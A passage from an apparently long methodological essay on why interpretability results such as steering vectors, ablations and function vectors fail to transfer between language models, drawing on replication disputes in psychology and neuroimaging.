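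If the difference is real, its cause is still unknown. Size is an unlikely cause, because Qwen2.5-7b is nearly as large as Llama 3 8B and has the Qwen pattern. The way the models split numbers cannot be the whole cause, because Gemma reads single digits as Qwen does. The Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned and the Qwen2.5 models apparently were not, so post-training remains a possible cause, as do architecture and training data.

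### Psychology's dispute over hidden moderators

Psychologists have argued for years about explanations of this kind, which appeal to hidden moderators. A moderator is a condition that affects whether an effect appears or how large it is. It is hidden if nobody knew about it when they designed the replication.

Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *Alleged Crisis and Illusion of Exact Replication*, argue that the same procedure can test different things at different times and places. In a 1959 experiment on whether people value a group more after a harsh initiation, women had to read obscene words aloud. Students today might find this funny rather than embarrassing, in which case an exact copy would no longer involve a harsh initiation. They make a similar point about the failed replication of the experiment on old age and walking speed, which took place in Belgium, with French words, some 20 years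 after the original. The Belgian students may not have associated old people with slow walking.

Stroebe and Strack conclude that a failed replication is uninformative unless the replicators show that they created the conditions the theory requires. They recommend a manipulation check, which separately measures whether the procedure affected the participants as intended. In the euro example, a team could check that model B's activations along the euro direction differ between euro and dollar contracts before looking at what B writes. This is good advice, but Stroebe and Strack admit that their explanations of the failures are speculative. FORRT, an organisation for training in open research, adds in its replication handbook that a sceptic could raise the same doubt about any original study, since a hidden moderator might have produced its result too.

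In 2016, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tried to measure how much context matters. They took the 100 published psychology studies that the Reproducibility Project had repeated and had psychologists rate how much each result was likely to depend on context. In *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything*, from the US National Center for Science Education, Van Bavel gives an example from each end of the scale. Whether an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" reassures African Americans could well depend on the decade and the city, while how people encode the shapes and colours of abstract objects probably does not. Studies rated as more dependent on context replicated less often (correlation −0.23, p = 0.024). Even at face value, this relationship is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

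In *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Yoel Inbar showed that the correlation between context ratings and replication disappears within each branch of the field. It was −0.08 among the social and personality studies and −0.04 among the cognitive ones, neither distinguishable from zero. Social psychology studies were rated much more dependent on context and also replicated less often (28% against 53% for cognitive studies), which was enough to produce a correlation overall.

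Van Bavel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tested whether the relationship differed between the two branches. They found no difference, but Inbar points out that a relationship absent from both branches would also pass that test. He accepts that context could still explain why cognitive studies replicate better. But the branches also differ in other ways, such as how often researchers test the same person under every condition, and we can't tell from these data which difference matters. The comparison between Qwen and the other families has the same weakness, and it includes only three families.

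Zwaan, also a psychologist, objects to the timing of these explanations. He compares the search for them to a Roman rain ritual whose believers hold that rain always follows a correct performance, so they look for mistakes only when it stays dry. Researchers, he says, likewise look for hidden moderators after a failed replication and never after a success. Researchers often do wait for a failure, but they don't have to. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* discusses a failure to confirm that eye movements improve memory, and argues that the replicators could have derived the relevant moderators from existing theories before they began.

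The best evidence on how often such moderators matter comes from projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of 125 samples. Fifteen findings replicated. Eleven of the 28 effects varied between sites by more than chance would predict. Most of these were among the largest effects, and only one averaged near zero. If hidden moderators explained the failed replications, more of the near-zero effects should have varied, appearing at some sites and not at others.

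In *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen examined 68 effects from 13 such projects and found no significant variation between sites in 48 of them. A non-significant test does not prove that there was no variation, but they conclude that moderators are unlikely where the average effect is zero and become more likely as it grows. *Kinds of Replication* treats these results as a problem for anyone who dismisses failed replications by pointing to culture or context.

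The projects could not detect a moderator that had changed everywhere since the original study, such as how shocking people find obscene words. They also compared people, who are much more alike than two model families are, so their results do not show that real differences between models are rare. But interpretability researchers can use the same reasoning. If an effect is strong in some target models and weak in others, something must moderate it. If it is near zero in every model except the original, a defender of the finding has to claim that the original model is unusual, and an artifact becomes the more plausible explanation.

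### When a difference counts as an explanation

A commenter on Zwaan's post said that hidden moderators are a perfectly good argument, as long as whoever invokes one takes responsibility for finding it. For a failed transfer, this means naming the difference between the models, using it to predict results in new cases and, where possible, changing it to see whether the effect changes too.

Dotsinski and colleagues did all of this for a moderator in their prompts. They suspected that GPT-2 small repeats the false claim about the iPhone because the prompt contains nearly the same sentence twice, and they predicted that rewording the second sentence would weaken the effect. When they ended the prompt with "What company developed iPhone?" instead, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the model's heads. The comparison is not entirely clean, because they also added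 some new prompts. They also expected the opening word "Redefine" to make no difference, but after they rescaled the two key heads, factual answers ranged from 31% with "Review" to 50% with "Validate".

Their explanation for differences between topics is less complete. Rescaling the heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject categories, including cars and computers. Product names in those two categories often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". If this explains the effect, it should be weaker for prompts that do not give the answer away. Results on a second dataset mostly fit that prediction, although prompts about arts and entertainment shifted more than expected. A stricter test would remove the company names and change nothing else in the prompts. Topic effects could also be mistaken for differences between models, because Dotsinski and colleagues selected the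 prompts separately for each model and the mix of topics may have differed.

Isolating a difference between models takes a comparison in which little else changes:

| Suspected difference | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Several training runs of one Pythia size |
| Size | Pythia models of different sizes |
| Post-training | The base and instruction-tuned versions of one model |
| Training data or architecture | Small models that the team trains itself, with one change at a time |

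A sensible first step is to compare two copies of model A that differ only in their random seed. If the copies differ from each other as much as A differs from B, there is no need to look for anything special about B.

It would be fairly easy to test whether post-training explains the difference in the number comparisons, because the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are public. If instruction tuning spreads the computation over many heads, the base versions should have a few dominant heads, as the Qwen models do, and an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3b should no longer have them.

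A prediction like this can also help distinguish a real difference from an artifact. Suppose that a steering effect fails in an instruction-tuned model B, and a defender blames the tuning. If the defender is right, the effect should appear in B's base version. If the original finding was an artifact, the base version has no such effect. With the figures from the earlier worked example, an artifact starts out 0.6 times as likely as the defender's explanation, and the probability of a positive result is 0.69 if the effect exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. A positive result lowers the ratio to about 0.04, while a negative result raises it to about 1.8. The starting ratio is generous to the defender, since any one named difference is less probable than the claim that the models differ somehow.

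Such comparisons are often impossible. As Trott notes, most developers do not release extra seeds or earlier stages of training, and the available models are not a representative sample of those that could exist. Outsiders also cannot retrain a large model with one thing changed. A search through existing models may find nothing that separates successes from failures, as happened with DoLa, a method that compares a model's layers to choose its next word. The defender can still name a difference and predict which untested models will show the effect. Without such a prediction, the claim that the models differ remains untested.

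## When the method was not carried over faithfully

A null result in the target model may also come from the experiment. The second team has to translate many of the first team's choices, because a layer number or an injection strength does not mean the same thing in another model. One bad translation can hide an effect that is really there. In the euro example, any of these mistakes could make model B seem to lack a euro direction:

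| Step | Mistake that could hide the effect |
|---|---|
| Layer | The team adds the direction after model B has already settled on a currency |
| Injection strength | The team copies the multiplier from model A, but B's activations are ten times larger |
| Token position | The team steers the fifth token from the end, which is the amount in A and a comma in B |
| Chat template and tokenizer | The team gives a chat model a bare contract, and it comments on the text instead of completing it |
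| Numerical precision | The team runs a compressed copy of B, and rounding swallows a small change |
| Type of ablation | The first team switched heads off by setting them to zero, and the second uses their average output |
| Scoring rule or judge | The code counts "euros" but not "EUR" |
| Feature dictionary | The dictionary for B comes from text with few contracts and has no euro feature |
| Ability | B often gets the currency wrong even without any intervention |

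### Layer and strength

Models have different numbers of layers, so teams often guess the corresponding layer from relative depth, converting layer 14 of 28 to layer 20 of 40. When Bhardia and colleagues studied number comparisons, the top head of Qwen2.5-3b was in layer 24 of 36. The same relative depth in Llama 3 8B would be layer 21 of 32, but its top head was in layer 15.

An intervention at the wrong layer can have no effect at all. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a prompt. They inserted the residual stream from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. It never did when they inserted it in the first three layers, but at the best layer the larger models did so more than 90% of the time.

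Injection strength is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose a team steers model A by adding a unit vector multiplied by 8 to the residual stream. If the stream at that layer has a norm (length) of 40, the added vector is 20% as long as the stream. In a model whose stream has a norm of 400, it is 2% as long. This proportion matters more than the absolute size because each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it. A team that reports using "the same setting" in the second model has therefore run a much weaker intervention, and would need a multiplier of 80 to match the original. The norm also tends to grow from early to late layers, so moving to another layer changes the strength too.

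Matching the proportion is a better starting point, but it does not guarantee a fair test. Armstrong and colleagues found that the proportion that works also varies between models. Steering too strongly can also produce a false null, because the model writes gibberish and the scoring code finds no euros in it.

Even with a well-chosen strength, steering may fail if the vector is poor. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) picked a strength for each steering method on separate calibration data and kept it fixed. On questions about hallucination, a vector built from contrasting prompts raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.58 to 0.84. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, lowered it to 0.28. With the contrast method, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.88 in Gemma-7B but only from 0.52 to 0.56 in Qwen2.5-7B,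 and it stayed at 0.58 in Llama-2-13B-chat. The weak results might reflect real differences between the models, but the gap between the two methods in Llama-2-7B-chat shows how much a null result can depend on the way a team builds its vector.

### Tokens, templates and precision

Researchers often specify a position by counting tokens, and the count changes with the tokenizer. Llama and Gemma tokenizers normally add a marker at the start of every text and Qwen's does not, which shifts every position by one. Positions counted from the end can also differ between chat and base models. A chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's messages from the model's, usually ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the last token is part of the template in a chat model and the last word of the prompt in a base model.

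The wording around the prompt also matters. Ding and colleagues kept the vector and strength fixed and changed the role description or the template. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the control score they had used for calibration fell from 0.78 to 0.67 with a changed role and to 0.72 with a changed template. The score hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B, but steering had achieved little in that model to begin with. Some of the drop in Llama may come from the added text rather than from weaker steering. Either way, a second team that used a different template could report a smaller effect in the same model.

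Numerical precision usually matters less. Most researchers run models with 16-bit numbers, and some compress them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 256 and 512 can only be even numbers, so adding 0.9 to an activation of 300 leaves it at 300. Few activations are that large, but rounding can also change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Studies that inject concepts into a model's activations have differed in precision and in when the injection begins.

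### Ablation and feature dictionaries

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different prompt.

In one small experiment, the choice of ablation method changed the result. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found a feature that responds to repeated phrases. Zero-ablating one attention head cut the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher began writing up a circuit in which that head drives the feature. But mean-ablating the same head raised the activity by 7%. The results probably differed because the head never outputs exactly zero during training, so forcing it to zero has unpredictable effects on the rest of the network.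 The choice doesn't always matter. When the researcher ablated another head, a different feature's activity fell by about 30% under both methods. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation.

Now imagine that the researcher had published the first result and that a second team had looked for the same circuit in another model with mean ablation. It would have found nothing, even if the two models were identical. The researcher could fairly reply that the method had changed, but this reply would also expose a weakness in the original claim, since the head may not drive the feature in Gemma either. (Mean ablation could also miss a real contribution if other heads take over when this one goes quiet.)

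Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in Pythia-1.4b. They ablated most of the network and measured how much accuracy the model regained when they restored certain connections. The gain was 76 percentage points with resample ablation, 14 with mean ablation and less than 1 with zero ablation. Zero ablation had damaged the model so badly that restoring a few connections could not help.

Feature dictionaries vary even when the model stays the same. When the Gemma researcher trained the autoencoder three times with different random seeds, the feature numbering changed each time, but the five highest-scoring features always included one for repeated phrases. A team therefore has to match features by what they respond to rather than by number. The size of an effect can also change. Removing the 50 most relevant features lowered the model's copying accuracy by 10, 19 and 12 percentage points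 in the three runs, so a second team could see an effect about half as large as the first team's only because it trained a new dictionary.

### Scoring and ability

Two teams can collect the same outputs and still disagree about whether an effect occurred. If steering raises the probability of "euros" from 1% to 30% while "dollars" stays at 60%, a rule that counts only the model's top choice shows no effect. Something like this happened in Llama-2-13B-chat, where steering left accuracy on the hallucination questions at 0.58 while Ding and colleagues' control score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. When another language model judges the answers, a new judge or a reworded instruction can also make two teams disagree. Comparing both judges with human labels for a hundred outputs would reveal this.

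A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections the test leaves intact. A circuit found by an automated search is a list of connections between components. A strict test keeps only those connections, while a lenient one keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised the measured accuracy of the same core circuit by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 in Pythia-1.4b. If the first team used the lenient test and the second used the strict one, a circuit could appear to fail in the target model even if the models did not differ.

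Carrying the method over faithfully doesn't help if the target model can't do the task. In the copying task, Pythia-70m gave the right word only 30% of the time for rare words and 67% for very common ones, while the larger models were right at least 93% of the time. Makou and colleagues suggest that some of their other results for Pythia-70m may have looked different because the measurements were noisier, rather than because the mechanism was different.

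### Different circuits that perform alike

In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues tested what happens to a circuit when only the input words change. The model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of them. For each of these five sets of words, they extracted a circuit from each of five Pythia models three times, giving 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, checks each connection and removes it if corrupting it barely changes the model's output.

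In Pythia-1.4b, most of the variation between circuits came from the search and not from the words. Two circuits from different bands of words shared on average 37% of all the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. The differences also had little effect on performance. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits helped with other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five bands recovered at least 99% of the performance that the strict common core lacked.

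One result fits less well. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the asymmetry did not appear in a second task, on grammar. Their evidence covers two simple tasks in one model family, but it is still a good reason not to infer from low overlap between circuits that the mechanisms differ. A team that compares a model with its fine-tuned version, for instance, should first extract the circuit twice from the same model to learn how much overlap to expect.

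The choice of search tool also affects the result. The original ACDC code failed on Pythia models, so Makou and colleagues used another implementation. They also tried EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. A team that tried only EAP-IG at that size could have concluded that these models have no compact copying circuit.

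Makou and colleagues' main conclusion is itself a null result, so their method might have missed real differences. To check this, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that they knew relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference.

### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Neuroscientists have measured how often a change of method alone changes a conclusion. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The scans were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

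No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, 21.4% to 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority; the maximum possible is 50%.

These figures imply that replication would often fail even with identical data. If one team found a significant result for one of the five disputed hypotheses, another of the teams checking it would report a null result 64% to 80% of the time.

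The teams agreed more than their conclusions suggest. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps of how strongly each part of the brain responded before they applied a cut-off for significance. Combining the maps showed consistent activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Some of the disagreement came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were roughly the reverse of the majority's, and at least four of those teams had failed to separate the response to gains from the brain's general response to the task. The choice of software may also have mattered, but the evidence was inconsistent. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports similar variability for a brain-imaging method that uses light.

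Nobody knows which of the nine hypotheses are true, so the 20% is a rate of disagreement, not error. Interpretability researchers can still learn from the maps. If two teams publish the effect at every layer and strength, rather than only a yes or no, they can see whether they disagree about the measurements or only about how large an effect must be to count.

### The dispute over the 36%

The best-known argument about unfaithful methods concerns the Reproducibility Project, in which a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies. The group reported in 2015 that 97 of the original results had been statistically significant, and that only about 36% of those were significant again.

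Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, replied that the project had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with high reproducibility. According to Medical Xpress (2016), they argued in part that many replications had used methods remarkably different from the originals. They said these "infidelities" had added random error, so the project had underestimated how many replications would fail by chance. They also argued that the infidelities had biased the replications towards failure, since replications succeeded less often when the original researchers had not endorsed the new protocol.

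The project's members replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016), accusing the critics of statistical misconceptions and of drawing causal conclusions from selected correlations. The second complaint is strong because researchers who know that their effect is fragile have more reason to object to a protocol, so studies without an endorsement might fail more often even if every protocol were perfect. The reply concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the agreement that the data gave no grounds for pessimism, although the reply had rejected their optimism just as clearly.

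Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested the charge directly in *Many Labs 5*. They took ten of the eleven studies whose original authors had raised concerns that the final protocol did not address. Only one of the ten had replicated. Before collecting any data, they revised each protocol with the help of expert reviewers, often the original authors. They then ran both the old and the revised protocols in many laboratories, with 13,955 participants in all. If poor protocols had caused the failures, the revised versions should have done much better.

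The revised protocols did hardly any better than the old ones. None of the ten effects was significant with the old protocol, and two were with the revised one. About nine would have been expected if the original results were accurate. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. The average difference between protocols was 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis, and the data ruled out an average improvement of more than about 0.05. Only one of the two significant effects was clearly larger with the revised protocol, and it was still 67% smaller than the original.

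This answers the objection for these ten studies, at least for the flaws that the reviewers could identify. It doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, because the old protocols were already careful, and if some of the original findings were false positives, no protocol could have made them replicate. Ebersole and colleagues also note that choosing studies by their authors' objections may have selected weak effects.

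Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, raise a different objection: nobody can tell whether 36% is low without a model of what to expect. In their first model, half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, a study has a 50% chance of detecting a true effect, and a false one has a 5% chance of looking significant. The share of significant findings that are true is then:

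(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

One might expect nearly all of these to replicate, since the project's replications had a 92% chance of detecting effects as large as those originally reported. But the reported effects were too large. A small study reaches significance mostly when luck exaggerates the effect, so in the model a true effect of 0.50 standard deviations appears in print as 0.79 on average. A replication designed to detect 0.79 has only a 63% chance of detecting 0.50, which gives an expected replication rate of:

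0.91 × 0.63 + 0.09 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58

The second model adds small, blameless differences in method. These tend to weaken the effect, because an original study that happened to use words suited to its hypothesis was more likely to reach significance, and a replication with new words loses that advantage. Wilson and Wixted assume that this reduces the effect by 0.1 standard deviations, which lowers the expected rate to 45%. An interpretability team that writes its own prompts should likewise expect a somewhat smaller effect than the original, even if it makes no mistakes.

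Their models also predict that 85% of the non-significant replications should show effects in the original direction, compared with 50% if all those findings were false. The actual figure was 73%, so many of the failures probably involved real effects. But the models do not establish that 91% of the original findings were true. If only one in five tested hypotheses is true and the second model's other assumptions hold, about 36% of the findings would replicate, matching the observed rate, even though only 71% would be true. That version predicts an average replication effect of about 0.36, though, well below the observed 0.50. Low power cannot explain the failures in *Many Labs 5*, because its samples were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time.

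### When "you did it differently" is a fair defence

No two experiments are identical, so a defender of the original finding can always truthfully say that the second team did something differently. This defence is fair if the defender names the difference and explains why it could hide the effect. Injecting at 2% of the residual stream instead of 20% is clearly such a difference, but a change in prompt order counts only if someone shows that order matters.

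How much a failed transfer counts against a finding also depends on how much the original team claimed. FORRT distinguishes a narrow reading of a finding, which only a very similar study can cast doubt on, from a broad reading, where any failure counts against the theory. If a team reports only that zero-ablating one head in Gemma weakens one feature, a null result with mean ablation doesn't contradict it. That null result is harder to dismiss if the team claims to have found what drives the feature.

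The design of *Many Labs 5* suggests how to settle such a dispute. Before the new test, the original team says which settings it would accept. The second team then runs both the copied and the corrected version on enough fresh prompts to detect an effect much smaller than the one first reported. If only the corrected version works, the original team's objection was right. If both work, the earlier null result was probably bad luck. If neither works, the second team has answered that particular objection.

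Some objections are easier to check, by running the second team's template, scoring code and type of ablation on model A. If the effect still appears, those changes are unlikely to explain the null result in model B, although they could still work less well there. This check doesn't rule out problems with the layer and strength, which have to be chosen separately for each model.

A determined defender of the original finding can then point to another difference in method. If the only proof of a good method is that it finds the effect, the argument is circular, a problem sociologists of science call the experimenters' regress. But the original team had a chance to name the important differences before the test, so an objection it raised only afterwards deserves less weight, unless it comes with a new prediction.

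If a developer explains a safety tool's failed test by saying that the outside testers used the wrong template, the original finding may be true, but the tool could fail in the same way when a customer changes the template. Ding and colleagues point out that people who deploy a steering method are unlikely to recalibrate it for every change in the text around a prompt.

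## When the original team searched harder for settings

In the euro example, suppose the first team works on model A for three months. It tries about 200 combinations of layers, injection strengths, prompts and sets of contracts, and its paper reports only the best one, which uses layer 14 and strength 8. A second team tests model B with those settings, or with 20 settings close to them, and finds nothing. The second team may have made no mistakes, and model B may have a good euro direction. But the second team's tuning budget, the number of settings it tried before reporting a result, was much smaller.

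Search effort becomes unequal because a full search takes a lot of computation and has to start again for each model. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers at five strengths each, which took 110 runs for every behaviour in every model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers all 80 layers of one model and all 64 of another, and concludes that a new model needs its own sweep.

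Reusing a published setting saves this work, but the setting may not suit the new model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues steered both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 because earlier methods had used that layer. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. For three of their four steering methods, Ding and colleagues settled on a strength of 20 for most models but only 2 for Gemma-7B. The best layer can also depend on the steering method. For one behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, *SteeringSafety* (2025) lists five methods with almost equal scores whose best layers ranged from 11 to 25.

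The search budget can change the size of the effect a team finds, as well as whether it finds one. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how well the training examples separated along the steering direction, then compared searches of different sizes. Before any steering, 36% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a set of test questions showed hallucination, the target behaviour. Five runs at the top-ranked layer raised this to 48%, 15 runs at the top three layers to 66%, and the full 110 runs to 80%. Three teams with these budgets would report gains of 12, 30 and 44 percentage points from the same model and test questions. This was an unusually bad case for the short searches. Across all models and behaviours, 15 runs typically achieved 97% of the full search's gain.

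### The arithmetic of a search

If the effect is real in both models and 2% of settings reveal it, a team that tries n settings at random finds at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.98^n. If neither model has the effect but each setting has a 1% chance of a false positive, the team finds at least one apparent success with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Chance of at least one success | 200 tries | 20 tries |
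|---|---|---|
| Real effect, 2% of settings work | 98% | 33% |
| No effect, 1% false positives | 87% | 18% |

If the effect is real, the chance that the first team succeeds with 200 tries and the second fails with 20 is 0.98 × 0.67, or about 66%. If there is no effect, the chance is 0.87 × 0.82, or about 71%. So the disagreement between the teams is almost no evidence about whether the second team searched too little or the first team found noise.

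The original team can check whether its winning setting was just lucky by fixing that setting and running it once more, on prompts that played no part in choosing it. If a setting that really works passes this check 90% of the time and a lucky one passes 1% of the time, a pass is 90 times as likely for a working setting as for a lucky one. The check only guards against luck, so it wouldn't catch a bug in the scoring code, which would produce the same false result on the new prompts.

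These figures hold only if the tries are independent, which they rarely are. Steering at layer 15 usually gives much the same result as steering at layer 14. If the 200 settings form 20 groups of ten that succeed or fail together, they count as only 20 tries, and the first team's chance of finding a real effect drops from 98% to 33%. Its chance of a false positive also drops, from 87% to 18%. The second team's 20 settings, all close to the published one, might then count as only two tries, with a 4% chance of success. Real teams also use experience to decide where to look, which can make their search much more effective than a random one.

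A team that finds no working settings can still put an upper limit on the share of settings that work. If a share p works, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Twenty failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only shares above about 15%. To rule out a share of 2%, the second team would need about 150 failures. The limit doesn't cover layers or strengths outside the range from which the team drew its settings at random.

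### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how much tuning matters for transfer. It took three methods that earlier researchers had tried on only a few models and tested them on many more. One was DoLa. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, are both meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will usually answer "small", because the examples show that the task is to give the opposite. The prompt "big:" alone doesn't show this.

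Researchers build and use a function vector in three steps:

1. They run the model on many prompts with ten examples each, and average the output of every attention head.
2. They rank the heads. To do this, they give the model prompts with random, uninformative examples, insert one head's average output, and measure how far the right answer recovers.
3. They add up the averages of the n best heads, multiply the sum by a strength λ, and add the result to the residual stream at one layer of a prompt without examples.

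A task vector is simpler. Researchers record the whole residual stream at one layer while the model reads a prompt with five examples, then overwrite the stream at that layer with the recording while the model reads a prompt without examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For function vectors, they tried eight head counts (from 2 to 1,024), eight strengths (from 0.5 to 64) and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. They compared this with the original study's default settings, which used two head counts, a strength of 1 and every layer, or 64 settings in the same model. For task vectors, they searched only over layers.

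They scored each method against the model's own accuracy when it sees five examples, known as five-shot accuracy. The table shows the percentage of model–task pairs that reached a given share of it:

| Method | 50% of five-shot | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

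At the 90% level, the default settings failed in 80% of pairs, and the full search reduced that to 48%. A team that used only the defaults would have reported many failed transfers that a longer search would have reversed. The defaults already included a search over layers, so a team that copied a single layer instead of searching would probably have done worse.

The task of naming capital cities shows how this happens. In GPT-J, the model the original study examined most closely, a vector built from just 2 of the 448 heads did nearly as well as possible. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The default settings for models of this size stop at 16 heads.

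But the longer search supported only part of the original claim. Function vectors are based on the idea that a few heads carry the information about a task. In Mistral, the intervention works, but apparently not because of just a few heads. The finding therefore transfers only if it is read as a claim about the vector's effect, not about where the model stores the information.

### What the search did not explain

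Even after the full search, 48% of pairs stayed below 90% of five-shot accuracy and 24% stayed below half. Some models did not respond at any layer. A code bug is unlikely to explain the task-vector failures, because the same method worked on all tasks in GPT-J, as the original study reported, but failed on many in Qwen2-7B.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a difference between the models that would explain the failures. They compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, attention type and several other features, and found no pattern. Post-training did not explain the failures either. Post-trained models responded better to function vectors on average than their base versions, but worse to task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of theSlarger models the team tried them on, those with at least 13 billion parameters. The team also suspected that the amount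 and quality of training data mattered, but could not test this without training models themselves.

Some of the remaining failures could still be due to the search, which left out many options even with 2,048 settings. For example, Da Silva and colleagues added each function vector at only one layer. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding it at several layers steers a model more effectively on complex classification tasks. In that paper, the best number of heads varied between models but hardly changed between languages within a model, which suggests that a team has to search for this number again for a new model but not for a new language.

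### Does taking the best score inflate the result?

Da Silva and colleagues report the highest score that any setting achieved on the test questions, which for function vectors were 50 word pairs per task. The top score usually reflects luck as well as a good setting. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%. With 50 word pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies will average about 82%. In a model with a five-shot accuracy of 90%, a vector that recovers 78% of that accuracy would seem to recover 91%.

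The real inflation is probably smaller, because every setting is tested on the same 50 word pairs and tends to fail on the same ones. But the full search had 32 times as many chances of a lucky score as the default settings, so luck may account for part of the rise from 20% to 52%. Luck can hardly explain the rise from 47% to 76% at the lowest level. A setting with a true accuracy of 20% has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring 45% or more on 50 word pairs, and 2,048 independent settings would produce at least one such score only about 6% of the time.

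The comparison itself is also slightly biased, since Da Silva and colleagues built the function vectors from prompts with ten examples but judged them against accuracy on prompts with five. Both biases make the method look better than it is, so the success rates are somewhat too high and the failures are more credible.

Researchers usually avoid this inflation by choosing the setting on one set of questions, the validation data, and reporting its score on another. Hundia and colleagues did this, and in one case the layer they chose lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 86% to 82% when it should have raised it. Reporting the best test score would have hidden that result. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method on the same prompts they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated those scores somewhat.

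### Hard to find or not there

Researchers disagree about how often steering fails only because the search for settings was inadequate. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful direction often exists but the right layer and strength are hard to find. They warn that tests with fixed settings "can conflate representational difficulty with optimization failure". For each of 20 concepts in three models, they ran a 50-trial search that used earlier results to choose what to try next. The search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its eventual best score, or 8.2 when they first limited it to the 15 most promising layers. Limiting the layers noticeably worsened the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

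This weakens the objection that a team searched too little if it has tried 20 well-chosen settings, though the number of trials varied widely between concepts. Robertson and colleagues measured progress towards the best score found, whether or not that score was good, so their result doesn't show that steering always works in the end. They also found that steering worked less well for concepts whose direction changed from one question to the next, even after a long search (a correlation of −0.46).

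Braun (2025) emphasizes this second problem in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Across 36 datasets, steering was more reliable where the training examples gave similar directions. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If so, tuning would not help. The evidence comes from one model, Llama-2-7B-chat.

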